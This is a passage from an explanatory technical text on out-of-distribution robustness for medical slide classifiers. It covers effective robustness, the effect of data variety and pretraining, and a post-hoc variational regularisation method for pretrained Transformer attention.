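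Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make the new hospital's results more predictable, but strong augmentation reduced the spread considerably. With so much variation, an improvement of 10 points in one penalised network could easily be luck. Comparing repeated runs of networks with matched accuracy at Hospital A is better here than relying on a fitted line.

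The line can also slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated, and proves a lower bound on shifted error for a linear classifier under these conditions. If something similar happened at Hospital A, choosing the size and penalty with the best validation accuracy would tend to select networks that do worse at Hospital B. Effective robustness would then need a downward-sloping baseline, and a penalty could lower accuracy at Hospital A and raise it at Hospital B while staying on the line.

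### More varied training data

Data variety is the confound that a design based on architecture is most likely to miss. Among the methods that Taori and colleagues tested, training on larger and more varied datasets was the only one that gave effective robustness on several kinds of natural shift. The gains on the new ImageNet test set were small and uneven:

| Model and extra training data | Effective robustness |
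|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 points |
| ResNeXt models, 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million images | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-101, the same 300 million images | −0.2 points |

The two bottom rows use the same images, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. EfficientNet-L2 also used a different training method. In a separate experiment, Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images per class. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness didn't change. More images of the same kind seem to raise accuracy without raising effective robustness, which images of a different kind can sometimes improve.

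Pretraining can also change the effect of regularisation. For photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the amount of weight decay during fine-tuning seemed to affect that line. For satellite images, both kinds of network followed the same line. A latent penalty might therefore have a different effect in a pretrained encoder than in one that Hospital A trains from scratch, so the crossed design should include both if both are candidates.

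Hospital A can test the effect of variety by holding the number of slides fixed. It might train one set of networks on 10,000 slides from one laboratory and another on 2,000 slides from each of five laboratories, training each set with and without the penalty. If the penalty helps only in the first set, it was partly making up for a lack of variety, and collecting slides from more laboratories may be more worthwhile.

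### Regularising a Transformer after training

Adding the regularisation to a pretrained model rules out differences in size and training data. Fehr and Henderson (2023) do this for language models in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, without changing the original weights.

The method changes the attention step, in which a Transformer compares a query vector with a set of stored vectors and outputs their weighted average. It treats each stored vector as the centre of a Gaussian and adds another component, a prior, whose mean and variance come from the vectors the model produces on its fine-tuning texts. If the Gaussians have almost no width and the prior has negligible weight, the model computes the same output as before.

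Widening the Gaussians pulls the output towards the query. For a query u and a single stored vector with mean μ and variance σ², the output is

(σ² u + √d μ) / (σ² + √d),

where d is the number of dimensions. With √d = 8 and σ² = 2, this is 0.2u + 0.8μ. If a change of domain moves μ by 1 and leaves u alone, the output moves by only 0.8. But a meaningful difference between two words shrinks by the same fifth, so this term on its own has the scaling problem described earlier. The prior works differently, since it pulls the output towards an average representation when it has enough weight relative to the stored vectors.

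The modified model draws no random samples during training or in use, whereas a variational encoder that runs on its means was still trained with noise. Any benefit must therefore come from the changed attention step.

Fehr and Henderson found a range of noise levels that didn't change the model's predictions. Higher levels changed the predictions without making the model worse overall, and often improved its summaries of texts from domains outside its training data. Because the model's size, weights and training data were held constant, this is evidence that latent regularisation itself can help under shift.

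The models still differ in tuning, because the regularised model has separate noise and prior settings for three groups of attention layers and the original has none. A fair test would choose those settings on familiar texts, because choosing them on the new domain would be oracle selection. The experiments also concern text summaries, so Hospital B would have to run its own test on slides. If its encoder is a Transformer, that test would need a sample of Hospital A's slides to estimate the prior, but no retraining.
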